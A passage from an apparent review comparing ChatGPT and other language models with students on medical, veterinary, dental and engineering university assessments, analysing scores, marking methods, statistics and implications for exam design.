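Beating every student is weak evidence of greater ability, because the classes had only two to eight students. An exam script of the same quality as the students' would come top one time in three in a class of two, and one time in nine in a class of eight. GPT-4 also had up to three chances per exam.

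In cancer epidemiology, the two full-length sets of answers each scored 70.0% and seemed too wordy, while the shortened set scored 74.3%. In two other courses, shortening the answers lowered the score by about 13 points because it removed details the lecturers wanted. The biostatistics lecturer had expected GPT-4 to fail questions with many linked steps, but it answered them all correctly. GPT-4 earned a B and a B+ on the ethics essay, but the lecturer found the answers bland and noted that they often avoided taking a position, although the question required one.

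The genomics lecturer first gave both GPT-4 scripts 100%, then cut them to zero for plagiarism because they were so similar. This happened partly because the study put two scripts from one model into the same small pile. Two classmates who both cheated with GPT-4 might well have been caught the same way, but if only one student had used it, there would have been no similar script to give them away.

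The blinding was also imperfect, as most of the lecturers on the five first-year exams correctly guessed which scripts came from GPT-4 before they were told. GPT-4's answers were long, explained obvious things such as what a box plot is, and opened and closed with similar phrases. Markers at Reading missed nearly all the ChatGPT answers in psychology. The first-year lecturers may have done better because it is easier to compare a handful of scripts closely.

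Kwong, Magnano and colleagues (2026), in *Designing life science assessments in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, reached a less favourable result with a newer model. They used worksheets that students complete outside class in a doctoral molecular biology course at Harvard Medical School. They sampled student answers from autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's general release, to be sure that students had not used it. Three graders marked all the answers blind against a rubric. On long questions about designing experiments, GPT-4o averaged 68%, below the course's pass mark of 80%, while the students averaged 91%.

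GPT-4o fell furthest behind the students on controls, the comparison conditions that allow a researcher to interpret an experiment. It often listed controls without explaining their purpose. When the researchers asked it to rewrite its answers with more detail about controls, it averaged 72%, compared with 84% for a new sample of students. With ten answers in each group, this gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed more because the student average was lower than because GPT-4o improved.

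The two studies' results probably differ because of the tasks and the students. Many of the Florida questions tested established knowledge, which GPT-4 explains well. On the Harvard worksheets, students applied methods they had just practised to an invented virus protein, and they could work in their own time. The model is not the reason, since the Harvard study used GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4.

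### Graphs and drawings

GPT-4 could not accept images when the Florida researchers tested it, so they described each figure's shapes, colours, labels and positions in words, without interpreting them. For questions that required a drawing, a researcher drew the answer by following GPT-4's instructions and tried not to add their own knowledge.

The virology figures came from published papers and had fuller labels, sometimes including a whole caption. The genetics figures showed simulated data, and GPT-4 got the worst marks on those questions. One lecturer commented "0—no clue". GPT-4 might have known the published figures from its training, so the researchers asked it 25 times to describe one of those figures without giving it any description. It declined or asked for more information 15 times and invented a detailed, fictional figure 10 times. It therefore seems not to have memorised the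 figure, though it may well have known the paper's findings.

These results may understate what a model can do with a graph itself, because a description in words is a poor substitute. GPT-4o accepts images, but it still did badly at Harvard when researchers showed it the result of a DNA footprinting experiment, which reveals where a protein binds to a strand of DNA. Its answers averaged 41% with a real laboratory image and 26% with a simplified drawing, and only 45% of them named the correct technique.

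Kwong and colleagues then wrote 14 multiple-choice questions about a graph from another technique and ran each one 30 times, with and without the graph. On the eight that needed only background knowledge, GPT-4o got 87% right either way. On the six that required reading the graph, it got 17% right with the graph and 4% without, while random guessing would have got about 22%. All its correct answers to those six with the graph came from one question.

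Stribling and colleagues recommend that take-home exams include complex figures based on simulated data and ask students to draw part of the answer. This advice may already be out of date. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97.2%, and also scored above 95% on the questions with images. The models still confused left and right on some X-rays and CT scans. Reading a scan is a different task from interpreting an unfamiliar laboratory graph, so lecturers who rely on such graphs should first test them on a current model.

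### Clinical cases at Stanford

Medical schools also test clinical reasoning by having students work through a patient's case as they receive new information. *Chatbot vs Medical Student Performance on Free-Response Clinical Reasoning Examinations* (Strong, DiGiammarino and colleagues, 2023) used 14 cases from final exams that first- and second-year students at Stanford had sat between 2019 and 2022. Each case had two to seven questions requiring written answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered every case twice, and two lecturers independently marked the answers with the original rubrics.

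In one question, a 32-year-old man with HIV has a headache, fever and confusion, and the candidate must summarise the case in at most 200 words and name the most likely diagnosis. The rubric gives one point each for details such as his age, each symptom and the normal brain scan, gives two points for a central nervous system infection, and deducts two points for exceeding the word limit. GPT-4 identified meningitis and scored 10 out of 12, losing two points for length.

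GPT-4 averaged 4.2 points more than the students, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.8. It beat their average on 11 of the 14 cases. Its passing rate was 93% and the students' was 85%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-3.5 scored 18 points below GPT-4 and passed 43% of the time. To check whether luck affected the results, the researchers ran one complex case 20 times on each model. GPT-4 passed every time and GPT-3.5 passed 35% of the time.

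Two features of the study favour the model. The markers knew they were marking a chatbot, because the students' marks came from earlier exams. The researchers also ran each case through ChatGPT beforehand and reworded questions it misinterpreted. ChatGPT had interpreted terms such as "problem list" differently from Stanford's teachers, so the researchers added explanations, which improved its answers. Problem lists were the only skill on which GPT-4 clearly beat the students, by 16 points, and some of that lead may come from the explanations, which the students did not have.

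Stanford's medical school had switched from open-book to closed-book exams by the time the study appeared, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT aces medical exams*. Strong and colleagues consider this a temporary solution because doctors combine information from many sources at work.

### One exam, three runs in 15 months

A model's mark on a written exam can fall as well as rise. *A pilot study of the performance of Chat GPT* (Ramlogan, Raman and Ramlogan, 2025) tested ChatGPT on a final-year dental exam from the University of the West Indies in Trinidad. The exam covered periodontology, the study of the gums and other tissues that support the teeth, and had 20 short-answer questions with no photographs or X-rays. The 22 students who sat it averaged 60%, and the best got 78%.

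The researchers told ChatGPT to respond as a dental student and gave it the marks and space available for each question. They ran the exam three times:

- In September 2023, GPT-4 scored 78%.
- In March 2024, GPT-4 scored 62% with the same prompts.
- About 15 months after the first run, GPT-4o scored 77%.

Two lecturers marked every script independently, and the final mark was the average of the two. Their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures how far two markers agree beyond what chance would produce:

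kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the markers would agree on 40% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 83%. This is usually considered good, but the markers still disagreed on some answers, so averaging their marks was sensible. Kappa is less useful when nearly every answer falls into the same category. If two runs of a model each get 99% of questions right, they will agree on about 98% by chance, and a single mismatch can pull kappa close to zero. The AC1 statistic in the Spanish study avoids this problem.

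A research assistant copied out the language model's answers from the first run by hand and mixed them in with the students' scripts. Ramlogan and colleagues describe this precaution only for the first run. The later answers came months after the exam, when the markers could more easily have known that a model wrote them.

GPT-4 made errors in the second run that it had not made in the first. One question was about Tarnow and Fletcher's classification of bone loss between the roots of a tooth, which has three classes based on depth in millimetres. GPT-4 described it correctly in September but gave a different grading system in March. It also left out a figure it had included in September for the increased risk of gum disease in people with diabetes.

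Ramlogan and colleagues had expected the model to improve with time. They suggest outdated sources, hallucinations or heavy online traffic as possible reasons it did not. OpenAI may also have changed the model it offered as GPT-4 between the two dates, as it did with GPT-3.5. The study has only one run per date, which is too few to distinguish such a change from ordinary variation between runs.

All three runs did worse than the students on two questions about classifying gum disease, which many students named among the easiest. The lecturers had taught the classification that the profession adopted in 2018, but ChatGPT sometimes used the older terms, probably because it had learned from far more text that uses the old system.

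In January 2025 the researchers also tested ten other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87%, nine points above the best student, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 78%. Llama 3.3 scored 55%, and Mistral NeMo, a small model that can run on a home computer, scored 49%. All ten were free to use, so a student's choice of model could change the score by as much as 38 points.

### Pooled results from 41 studies

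*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) combined 207 scores from 41 studies published up to August 2025, covering preclinical subjects such as anatomy, biochemistry and pathology. The researchers included only questions in English, excluded those with images wherever they could separate them, and used only each model's first run with a plain prompt.

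| Models | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0–91.9% |
| Claude 3 to 3.7 | 86.2% | 81.7–89.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.0% | 78.0–90.3% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4–85.0% |
| Gemini series | 75.5% | 68.0–81.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.4% | 54.0–81.4% |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2–64.3% |

Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot rank in the same order in the meta-analysis as in the biochemistry study. The match is not independent confirmation, because two of that study's three researchers also worked on the meta-analysis, and their study appears to meet its inclusion criteria.

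GPT-4 answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for GPT-3.5. Cheverko and colleagues wrongly describe GPT-4 as about three times more likely to answer correctly. Their figure of 3.13 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer, about 4.5 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4's reported accuracy varies widely between studies, from 50% to 92% in physiology and from 62% to 100% in gross anatomy. Cheverko and colleagues found that the version of OpenAI's model explained about 55% of the variation in its scores. The type of question, its source and whether the answers were likely to be online each explained no more than 3%. The last result suggests that access to published answers did not inflate the scores much, but the test is rough because the researchers often had to infer whether the questions were online.

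Small samples probably explain some of the remaining variation. The median set had 31 questions, and on a set of that size a model with a true rate of 82% could easily score 14 points higher or lower. The researchers did not rate the quality of the studies, so a careful test and a careless one of the same size count about equally. At least one of their figures is doubtful, because they give GPT-3.5 a pooled accuracy of 83% in anatomy but elsewhere put the older models at 65% or below in every subject.

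The meta-analysis has no pooled comparison with students. Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues cite a 2024 review of medical licensing exams in which GPT-4 beat the student average in 13 of 17 comparisons, versus 7 of 20 in Newton and Xiromeriti's review, which covers many subjects besides medicine. GPT-4 may do better against medical students than against students in other subjects, since medical exams reward recall of established facts. The pooled accuracy of 82% doesn't show whether this is true, because it would be 9 points above the biochemistry class's average and 7 points below the fourth-year students' average on their midterm.

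## Physiology exams for veterinary and medical students

Medical and veterinary students learn much the same core physiology, but published comparisons of ChatGPT with these students on physiology exams reach opposite conclusions. Researchers in Lyon concluded that ChatGPT outperforms medical students, while researchers in Georgia concluded that it underperforms veterinary students. ChatGPT's marks were almost the same in both studies, at 75% and 77%, but the veterinary students' marks were 30 points higher than the medical students'.

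### Forty-one ChatGPT scripts in Lyon

*The conversational AI "ChatGPT" outperforms medical students on a physiology university examination* (Soulage, Van Coppenolle and Guebre-Egziabher, 2024) compares the marks of 41 sets of ChatGPT answers to a medical physiology exam with those of 24 students. ChatGPT's median mark was 75% and the students' was 56%. All 41 ChatGPT scripts passed, while seven students (29%) failed. The manuscript dates from 2023, so the model was probably GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

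The middle half of the ChatGPT scripts scored between 66% and 84%, and the middle half of the students scored between 43% and 65%. If both sets of marks roughly follow a bell curve, the typical ChatGPT script would rank near the 90th percentile of the class, and a randomly chosen ChatGPT script would score higher than a randomly chosen student about four times in five.

Most studies run a model once or twice, so the Lyon data show unusually well how much its mark can vary on one exam. A student who cheated with ChatGPT could easily have got 66% or 84%, depending on which answer it gave. This casts some doubt on explanations for the fall in GPT-4's mark on the dental exam in Trinidad, from 78% to 62% in six months. If its marks there varied as much as in Lyon, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by 16 points or more about four times in ten.

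Repeating the exam 41 times gives a good estimate of ChatGPT's typical mark on that exam, but the model might do worse on a different physiology exam. The class was also small. Seven of the 24 students failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 15% to 49%. ChatGPT passed all 41 times, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Soulage and colleagues worry most about online exams, where students can easily use ChatGPT to cheat. Their data support that worry well, because a weak student in this class would have scored much higher by submitting ChatGPT's answers. The broader claim in their title, that ChatGPT outperforms medical students, is based on one exam and one class.

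### One veterinary paper and three models

Bayer, Ince Araci and Gürkan (2024), in *ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4 and Google Gemini are Compared with Students*, gave three models a physiology exam that veterinary students had taken. GPT-4o, then new, scored 90%, followed by Gemini and then GPT-4. All three passed and outscored the students.

Anyone who had submitted GPT-4o's answers to this exam would have passed with a high mark, which is useful for the teacher who set it to know. The result is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4o knows physiology, because a score on one short exam has a wide margin of error.

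It is weaker still as a ranking of the models. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can separate two models. If there were six such questions and Gemini got four of them right, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. Gemini would have to get all six right before chance became an unlikely explanation, at about 3%. Pooled results from 41 studies put GPT-4 about six points above the Gemini series, the reverse of the order here, so Gemini's second place may well be due to luck or the particular version tested.

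The three models' wins over the students are also not fully independent, because all three models answered the same questions and were compared with the same class. If the class was weak that year, or the exam covered a topic the lecturer had taught in a hurry, the comparison would favor all three models.

### Fifteen veterinary courses in Georgia

Coleman and Moore (2024), in *Two artificial intelligence models underperform on examinations in a veterinary curriculum*, used a much larger sample of 495 multiple-choice and true/false questions from 15 third-year courses. They entered the questions into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three times each and compared the answers with those of the course coordinators. According to the review *ChatGPT in veterinary medicine* (Chu, 2024), the study took place at the University of Georgia and used the faculty's own questions.

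GPT-3.5 scored 55%, GPT-4 77% and the students 86%. With 495 questions, the margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 3.7 points, and the students would still be ahead if that margin were doubled to allow for related questions. The sample is less useful for comparing courses, since there are only 33 questions per course on average.

The true/false questions make the scores look closer than they are. A candidate who knows nothing gets about half of them right. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance g of guessing right, the expected score s is k + (1 − k)g, so

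k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

The proportions of the two question types affect the result, but the two extremes are easy to work out:

| | Score | Share known, if all questions had four options | Share known, if all were true/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 77% | 69% | 54% |
| Students | 86% | 81% | 72% |

The students' lead over GPT-4 grows from 9 points to 12 in one case and to 18 in the other. Real candidates rarely guess blindly, so these figures overcorrect, but correcting for guessing clearly widens the lead. GPT-3.5 may have scored 55% with very little veterinary knowledge.

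### Why the two verdicts differ

The Lyon and Georgia groups both tested ChatGPT in its first year or so, so the age of the models cannot explain why their results disagree. Age does matter when applying either result to students now. GPT-4 scored 22 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the Georgia questions, close to the 23-point gap in the pooled results, and later models have improved further.

More specialised courses may account for some of the difference. Third-year veterinary students learn to treat several species, and far more has been written about human medicine. Models also have difficulty with specialist questions in human medicine. Chu reports that on a self-assessment programme for kidney specialists, GPT-4 got 73.7%, Claude 2 got 54.4% and the open models got between 17.1% and 30.6%. But GPT-4's 77% in Georgia is only about five points below its pooled score of 82% on preclinical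 medical questions, so the specialised content probably lowered its score by no more than a few points.

Question types do not help much either. True/false questions shrink the gap between candidates, so without them GPT-4 would probably have fallen further behind.

The Georgia and Lyon studies differ most in their students. The Georgia class averaged 86%, while the median student in Lyon got 56% and nearly three in ten students there failed. Lecturers in Georgia wrote questions on what they had just taught, and many of the weakest students may have left by the third year. Whether the model "outperforms" or "underperforms" the class depends mostly on which of these groups it is compared with.

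*Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, and Gemini performance versus students* tested five chatbots on 200 multiple-choice questions for a medical neuroscience course, giving each chatbot five attempts. The chatbots averaged 67.2%, which was 7.4 points below the students, who therefore averaged about 75%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (83%) and GPT-4 (81.7%) both scored above the student average. The other three (GPT-3.5, Copilot and Gemini 1.5 Flash) must then have averaged about 57%.

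GPT-4 scored 77% in Georgia (class average 86%), 82% in neuroscience (75%) and 85% in the biochemistry course described earlier (73%). Three exams are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the questions students answer well are not always the ones GPT-4 answers well. A student may get a question right because the lecturer stressed the point in class, which doesn't help the model.

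### A veterinary final exam in Hong Kong

In *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations* (2025), Alonso Sousa, Bukhari and colleagues tested nine newer models in January and February 2025. They used 250 questions from the final qualifying exam of the veterinary degree at City University of Hong Kong. Each question describes a clinical case and offers five options. Outside experts reviewed the drafts, qualified veterinarians tried out the questions, and universities in Britain, Australia and the United States helped benchmark them. The university keeps the questions confidential, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

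The researchers opened a new account for each chatbot, used the same short prompt throughout and entered the questions five at a time. They attached pictures as image files.

| Model | Access | All questions | Kappa, text questions | Kappa, image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.5 | Paid | 90.8% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT o1 Pro | Paid | 90.4% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Copilot | Free | 85.6% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
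| DeepSeek R1 | Free | 85.6% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT 4o | Paid | 85.5% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | Free | 79.6% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Grok 3 | Paid | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2 | Free | 77.2% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Kimi 1.5 | Free | 64.8% | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The best model answered 65 more questions correctly than the worst. Choosing a good model mattered more than paying for one, since Copilot and DeepSeek R1 were free and scored within about five points of the top. The top two models were 0.4 points apart, a difference of one question.

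Kappa here measures each model's agreement with the answer key. With five options, chance agreement is about 20%, so kappa equals the guessing correction above, and a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to about 90% correct. If all the Georgia questions had offered five options, GPT-4's 77% would correspond to a kappa of 0.71, but the true/false questions make the actual figure lower. Most of the Hong Kong models did better than that on an exam meant for graduating veterinarians. This supports the view that the Georgia result partly reflects the use of older models, although the two exams differ and nobody has given the Georgia questions to the newer models in a matching test.

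### Where the Hong Kong students come in

In the Hong Kong study, Alonso Sousa and colleagues could not determine whether any model beat the class because they had no access to the students' average scores. Their only information about student performance was what instructors expected. A question counted as easy if at least 70% of the instructors expected students to answer it correctly, medium if 40% to 69% did, and hard if fewer did.

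These bands are a rough guide to how students perform. If every instructor thinks a typical student has a 45% chance of answering a question correctly, none of them expects a correct answer, so the question counts as hard even though nearly half the class may get it right.

The university also sets the exam's pass mark by judgement, using a modified Angoff method. A trained panel goes through the questions and decides how well a candidate who only just deserves to pass should do. This keeps the standard independent of how strong a particular class is, so the pass mark cannot stand in for the class average. All nine models would have passed if the pass mark were 64% or lower.

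On the easy questions, all nine models agreed completely with the answer key. On the medium ones, the top two models stayed above a kappa of 0.90, while Grok 3, Gemini 2 and Kimi 1.5 fell to between 0.60 and 0.79. On the hard questions, the top two, GPT-4o and Copilot scored between 0.60 and 0.79, which corresponds to roughly 68% to 83% correct. Kimi 1.5 scored between 0.21 and 0.39, or about 37% to 51% correct. So the models tend to do worse on questions that teachers expect students to find hard, but the best ones still correctly answered most of the questions that most instructors expected students to miss.

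Some of the hard questions may have been flawed. All nine models missed the same six, and more than half of the models missed 21. When faculty reviewed these, they found that several had wording that could mislead a candidate. Dropping all six would raise ChatGPT 4.5 from 90.8% to 93.0%. That would be fair only if the questions were faulty, because removing questions that the models miss always raises their scores. Models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake, as the three ChatGPT versions in Giessen did on the kidney question. Alonso Sousa and colleagues suggest having models sit a draft exam so that teachers can recheck the questions the models miss.

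### Pictures and species

Eight of the nine models did worse on questions with images than on those without, and GPT-4o did about equally well on both. The drop was largest for Grok 3 and Gemini 2, at 0.12 in kappa, or nearly ten percentage points. Only some of the questions had images, so each gap is uncertain.

DeepSeek R1 takes only text, and its website could at most extract written words from an attached picture, yet it scored 0.78 on image questions and 0.79 on the others. The written case was probably enough to answer many of the image questions, as it was for GPT-4 on the German licensing exam. The scores on image questions are therefore weak evidence of how well any of these models can read an X-ray.

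The kappa figures are also inconsistent. Copilot and DeepSeek R1 each have an overall kappa of 0.82, higher than their kappas on both text and image questions. If those two groups make up the whole exam, this is not possible beyond small rounding effects. Alonso Sousa and colleagues contrast 89% for OpenAI's models on image questions with 57% for GPT-4 on a British orthopaedic surgery exam, and call this a significant improvement. That comparison needs care because the two exams cover different subjects and the kappas in their own results imply about 85%, not 89%.

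The results give mixed support to the idea that models know less about animals because most medical text is about people. The models agreed most often with the answer key on cardiology, endocrinology, cancer and eye disease, where veterinary and human medicine overlap. They did worse on dentistry, behaviour, anaesthesia and soft tissue surgery. But their scores were among the lowest on dogs and on exotic animals such as reptiles and birds, and among the highest on cats. A shortage of text can hardly explain the poor result on dogs. The dog questions may have been harder, which the students' marks could have shown.

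### Assessments that were hard for ChatGPT

*ChatGPT and Academic Integrity* (Hinchcliffe, Fergani and Zajitschek, 2026) compared ChatGPT running GPT-4 with students on 131 assessments from 40 modules in biological and environmental sciences at a British university. ChatGPT did best on tests and exams, particularly multiple-choice ones, and on essays at some levels of study. It did badly on tasks that required students to collect data in class, work together, or produce reports, posters or presentations. Its work was often superficial and vague, though better than the researchers had expected.

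The paper appeared in 2026, but the project began much earlier. *Designing assessments in higher education*, a conference summary from Liverpool John Moores University, describes it as a response to the 2023/24 academic year, when teachers could not predict which assignments ChatGPT could do. The results therefore show where a model from that period failed, and some of the barriers have weakened since.

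The tasks on the list were hard for different reasons. A chatbot cannot measure a classmate's heart rate in a laboratory, however well it writes. But current chatbots can produce slides, charts and formatted reports as finished files, so a lecturer who relies on the 2023/24 result for posters and presentations should test these formats again. Students who collect class data can still paste their measurements into a chatbot and ask for the analysis and discussion.

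Hinchcliffe and colleagues recommend individual tasks that require students to connect several levels of biology, such as cells, organs and whole animals, and apply them to clinical or experimental situations. The evidence for this advice is mixed. GPT-4o fell well short of the Harvard students at designing experiments, but GPT-4 beat the Stanford students on clinical cases, so a scenario alone is weak protection against language models. They also advise departments to keep checking assessments against new models and to move tests of basic knowledge from online to in-person exams, which is safer advice.

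Some physiology teachers have replaced the written exam. The American Physiological Society's *How physiology educators are adapting to artificial intelligence* describes a heart and lung course with an oral final. Each student spends 20 minutes teaching how oxygen travels from the air to the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that use it, and then answers questions for ten minutes. The teacher says that AI cannot help with the questions and helps little with the presentation. The first claim is convincing if the student is alone with the examiner, but the second is doubtful because a chatbot can draft a clear 20-minute explanation for the student to rehearse. The examiner therefore has to judge the student's understanding mainly from the answers. At half an hour each, examining the 24 students in Lyon would take 12 hours, and examining a class of 200 would take 100.

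## Engineering assessments across several universities

Much of an engineering degree is assessed outside exams, through laboratory reports, design projects, presentations and code. In early 2023, lecturers at seven Australian universities decided to test ChatGPT on their own courses, including all of these kinds of work. They judged whether its work would pass and did not compare it with the marks of a class. A larger study at a Swiss university also used pass marks, and had GPT-4 grade the written answers.

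### Ten subjects in early 2023

In *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment*, Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on every assessment task in ten subjects. The subjects ranged from first-year mathematics, physics and programming to a chemical engineering laboratory, renewable energy and research methods.

The lecturer responsible for each subject first pasted the question into ChatGPT unchanged. If the answer would have failed, the lecturer rewrote the prompt and tried again until ChatGPT passed or a pass looked impossible. The team recorded how much rewriting each pass took. A minor change might add context or specify the structure of the answer. A major change was one that a student could make only with a solid idea of what the answer should look like. ChatGPT accepted only text at the time, so when a physics question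 included a drawing of three forces pulling on a screw, the lecturer had to describe the size and direction of each force in words.

Questions with one right answer received a percentage mark. For everything else the lecturers decided only whether the work would pass, because they knew that ChatGPT had written it and thought this would bias a finer mark. They used four ratings:

- **Pass:** the work would earn at least a passing grade.
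- **Possible pass:** the work is on the borderline, and the result depends on another part of the assessment or on some repair by the student, such as replacing an invented reference with a real one.
- **Component pass:** the work fails as a whole, but some parts of it would pass. ChatGPT could write the discussion in a laboratory report, for example, but could not take the measurements.
- **Fail:** the work would not pass.

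Nikolic and colleagues then judged each type of task as a contest between ChatGPT and the security of the assessment.

| Type of task | How ChatGPT did in 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Online quizzes | Passed eight of nine, with 52% to 100% | Vulnerable |
| Numerical assignments and exams | Passed four of six | Slightly vulnerable |
| Programming | Solved short exercises, failed both projects | Vulnerable |
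| Reflection and critical thinking | Passed most tasks if the prompt was detailed | Vulnerable |
| Presentations and interviews | Wrote usable scripts, could not take questions | Tie |
| Laboratory reports | Wrote parts of the report, could not do the experiment | Tie |
| Project reports | Helped with parts, but stayed too general | Secure |
| Visual work, such as mind maps | Passed one of five | Secure |
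| Research writing | Invented references, wrote too little | Secure |

ChatGPT passed three subjects overall: mathematics (58%), physics (57%) and programming (68%). It failed five, and the results in two others were too close to call.

In mathematics ChatGPT often explained the method correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. One question asked for the eigenvalues of a matrix with the rows (1, 1, 2), (0, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 3). Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors, and here they are the diagonal entries 1, 2 and 3, because every entry below the diagonal is zero. ChatGPT found one eigenvalue on its first attempt, two on another and all three on another, but it got the vectors wrong every time. Marks for correct working kept its score above 50%.

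The 58% also assumes that students could use ChatGPT throughout, although two face-to-face exams carry 70% of the mathematics mark. ChatGPT earned about 20 marks in the quizzes and assignments worth the other 30%. A student who cheated only on those would still need about 30 of the 70 exam marks to pass the subject, or 43%, which is lower than the overall pass mark of 50%.

The conclusion about programming is based on work that the team classified under other categories. ChatGPT got full marks on the final exam, which had eight short problems, and 87% on the weekly exercises. The team classified only two tasks as code submissions. Both were projects that required a program to analyse a data file, and ChatGPT scored 30% and 0% on them.

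### The same tasks a year later

In *ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, SciSpace and Wolfram versus Higher Education Assessments*, Nikolic, Sandison and colleagues repeated the test on the same ten subjects in February and March 2024. They ran GPT-3.5 again and added GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini. They also connected GPT-4 to the calculation engine Wolfram for numerical tasks and to SciSpace, a search tool for research papers, for research writing.

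The table below compares GPT-3.5 in 2023 with GPT-4 in 2024, using the 2024 grouping of the tasks. The percentages are plain averages of the marks. The other figures are the number of tasks rated as an outright pass.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-3.5, 2023 | GPT-4, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online quizzes | 7 | 61% | 76% |
| Numerical assignments and exams | 10 | 54% | 76% |
| Programming | 4 | 54% | 52% |
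| Reflection and critical thinking | 15 | 9 passes | 12 passes |
| Research writing | 10 | 1 pass | 7 passes |
| Project reports | 5 | 1 pass | 2 passes |
| Visual work | 5 | 1 pass | 2 passes |
| Laboratory reports | 5 | 0 passes | 0 passes |
| Presentations and interviews | 12 | 0 passes | 0 passes |

Research writing is the only type of assessment that went from secure to vulnerable. In 2023 ChatGPT failed six of the ten research writing tasks, and invented sources were a major reason. It once gave a full reference, including a digital identifier, for a paper that did not exist. GPT-4 failed none of the ten. In numerical work, ChatGPT's narrow win became a clear one with GPT-4. The other verdicts changed little, although two laboratory reports rose from component passes to possible passes with GPT-4.

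Nikolic and colleagues report relative gains for GPT-4 of 24% on quizzes and 41% on numerical tasks, which equal 15 and 22 percentage points. GPT-4 beat the 2023 mark in 16 of these 17 tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. The numerical gain came mainly from GPT-4's new ability to write and run a short Python program instead of calculating in prose. This also explains why the Wolfram connection, which the team predicted in 2023 would be a "game changer", made so little difference. GPT-4 averaged 74% on the numerical tasks with it and 76% without. Copilot averaged only 42%, although Microsoft built it on GPT-4, so the underlying model is a poor guide to how well a product will work for a student.

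Four of the subjects have enough numerical marks to estimate a final result. If the laboratory work in physics and manufacturing earns nothing, the published marks and weights give these totals:

| Subject | GPT-3.5, 2023 | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-4, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58% | 66% | 95% |
| Programming | 68% | 69% | 66% |
| Physics | 57% | 49% | 69% |
| Manufacturing | 47% | 29% | 52% |

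GPT-4 would have passed all four. GPT-3.5 would have passed physics in 2023 and failed it by one mark in 2024. In manufacturing, its quiz mark fell from 100% to 60% and its exam mark from 64% to 38%. A changed model or ordinary variation between runs could explain these falls, as well as GPT-4's lower mark on the dental exam in Trinidad.

GPT-4 still did badly on questions that depended on complicated figures. It scored 17% on a manufacturing assignment of this kind, and no other tool scored above 18%. The team therefore recommended using complex figures and tables as protection for at least another 12 months, which ended in early 2025.

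The ratings are less stable than the marks. The 2023 publication lists a spoken defence of a laboratory proposal as a possible pass, but the 2024 comparison lists the same result as a fail. ChatGPT's script had not changed, so the difference must come from the lecturers' judgement or from how they applied the category.

### What a pass standard can and cannot show

A pass mark does not depend on who enrolled that year, whereas the verdict on ChatGPT in the physiology exams in Lyon and Georgia depended mostly on the class. Grading a chatbot against a pass mark also shows whether somebody who has learned nothing could get the credit, which is what worries universities most. And it works for tasks such as portfolios and team projects, where the students' marks would be hard to compare with a chatbot's.

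Nobody can tell from these results how the model ranks among students. GPT-4's 80% on a physics exam might be the best mark in the class or an ordinary one. Comparing it with students requires an exam with known class results, such as the thermodynamics exam at Kaiserslautern. A pass rating also hides large differences, because work worth 51% and work worth 95% both pass. Near the threshold, a small difference can change the result, as in manufacturing, where five marks made the difference between a fail and a pass.

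The prompting in the Australian studies probably makes ChatGPT look more useful to a weak student than it was. Nikolic and colleagues acknowledge that, because they mark student work for a living, they knew how to adjust a prompt to improve the result. They could also stop when an answer was good enough. A student who does not know the subject may hand in the first answer, or replace a good answer with a worse one. The results for unmodified prompts are closer to what such a student would get.

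### Fifty courses at EPFL

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, applied a pass standard on a much larger scale. They collected 5,579 questions in English and French from past exams, assignments and exercise sessions in 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The questions were mostly in science, mathematics and computing. About 62% were multiple-choice and the rest needed a written answer.

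GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered every question under eight prompting strategies. Three had the model answer directly, given the question alone, given one worked example, or in the role of named experts. Three had it reason first, without examples, with examples, or as a discussion among imagined experts. The last two had it review and revise its own answer. A student who has read a little about prompting could use any of the eight.

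GPT-4 averaged 55.9% when it received only the question and 65.1% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Borges and colleagues then combined the eight prompting strategies by majority vote, taking the most common answer to each question, or the most common grade if the answer was written. This raised GPT-4's average to 65.8%, 0.7 points above the step-by-step prompt alone. GPT-3.5 reached 52.2% by majority vote.

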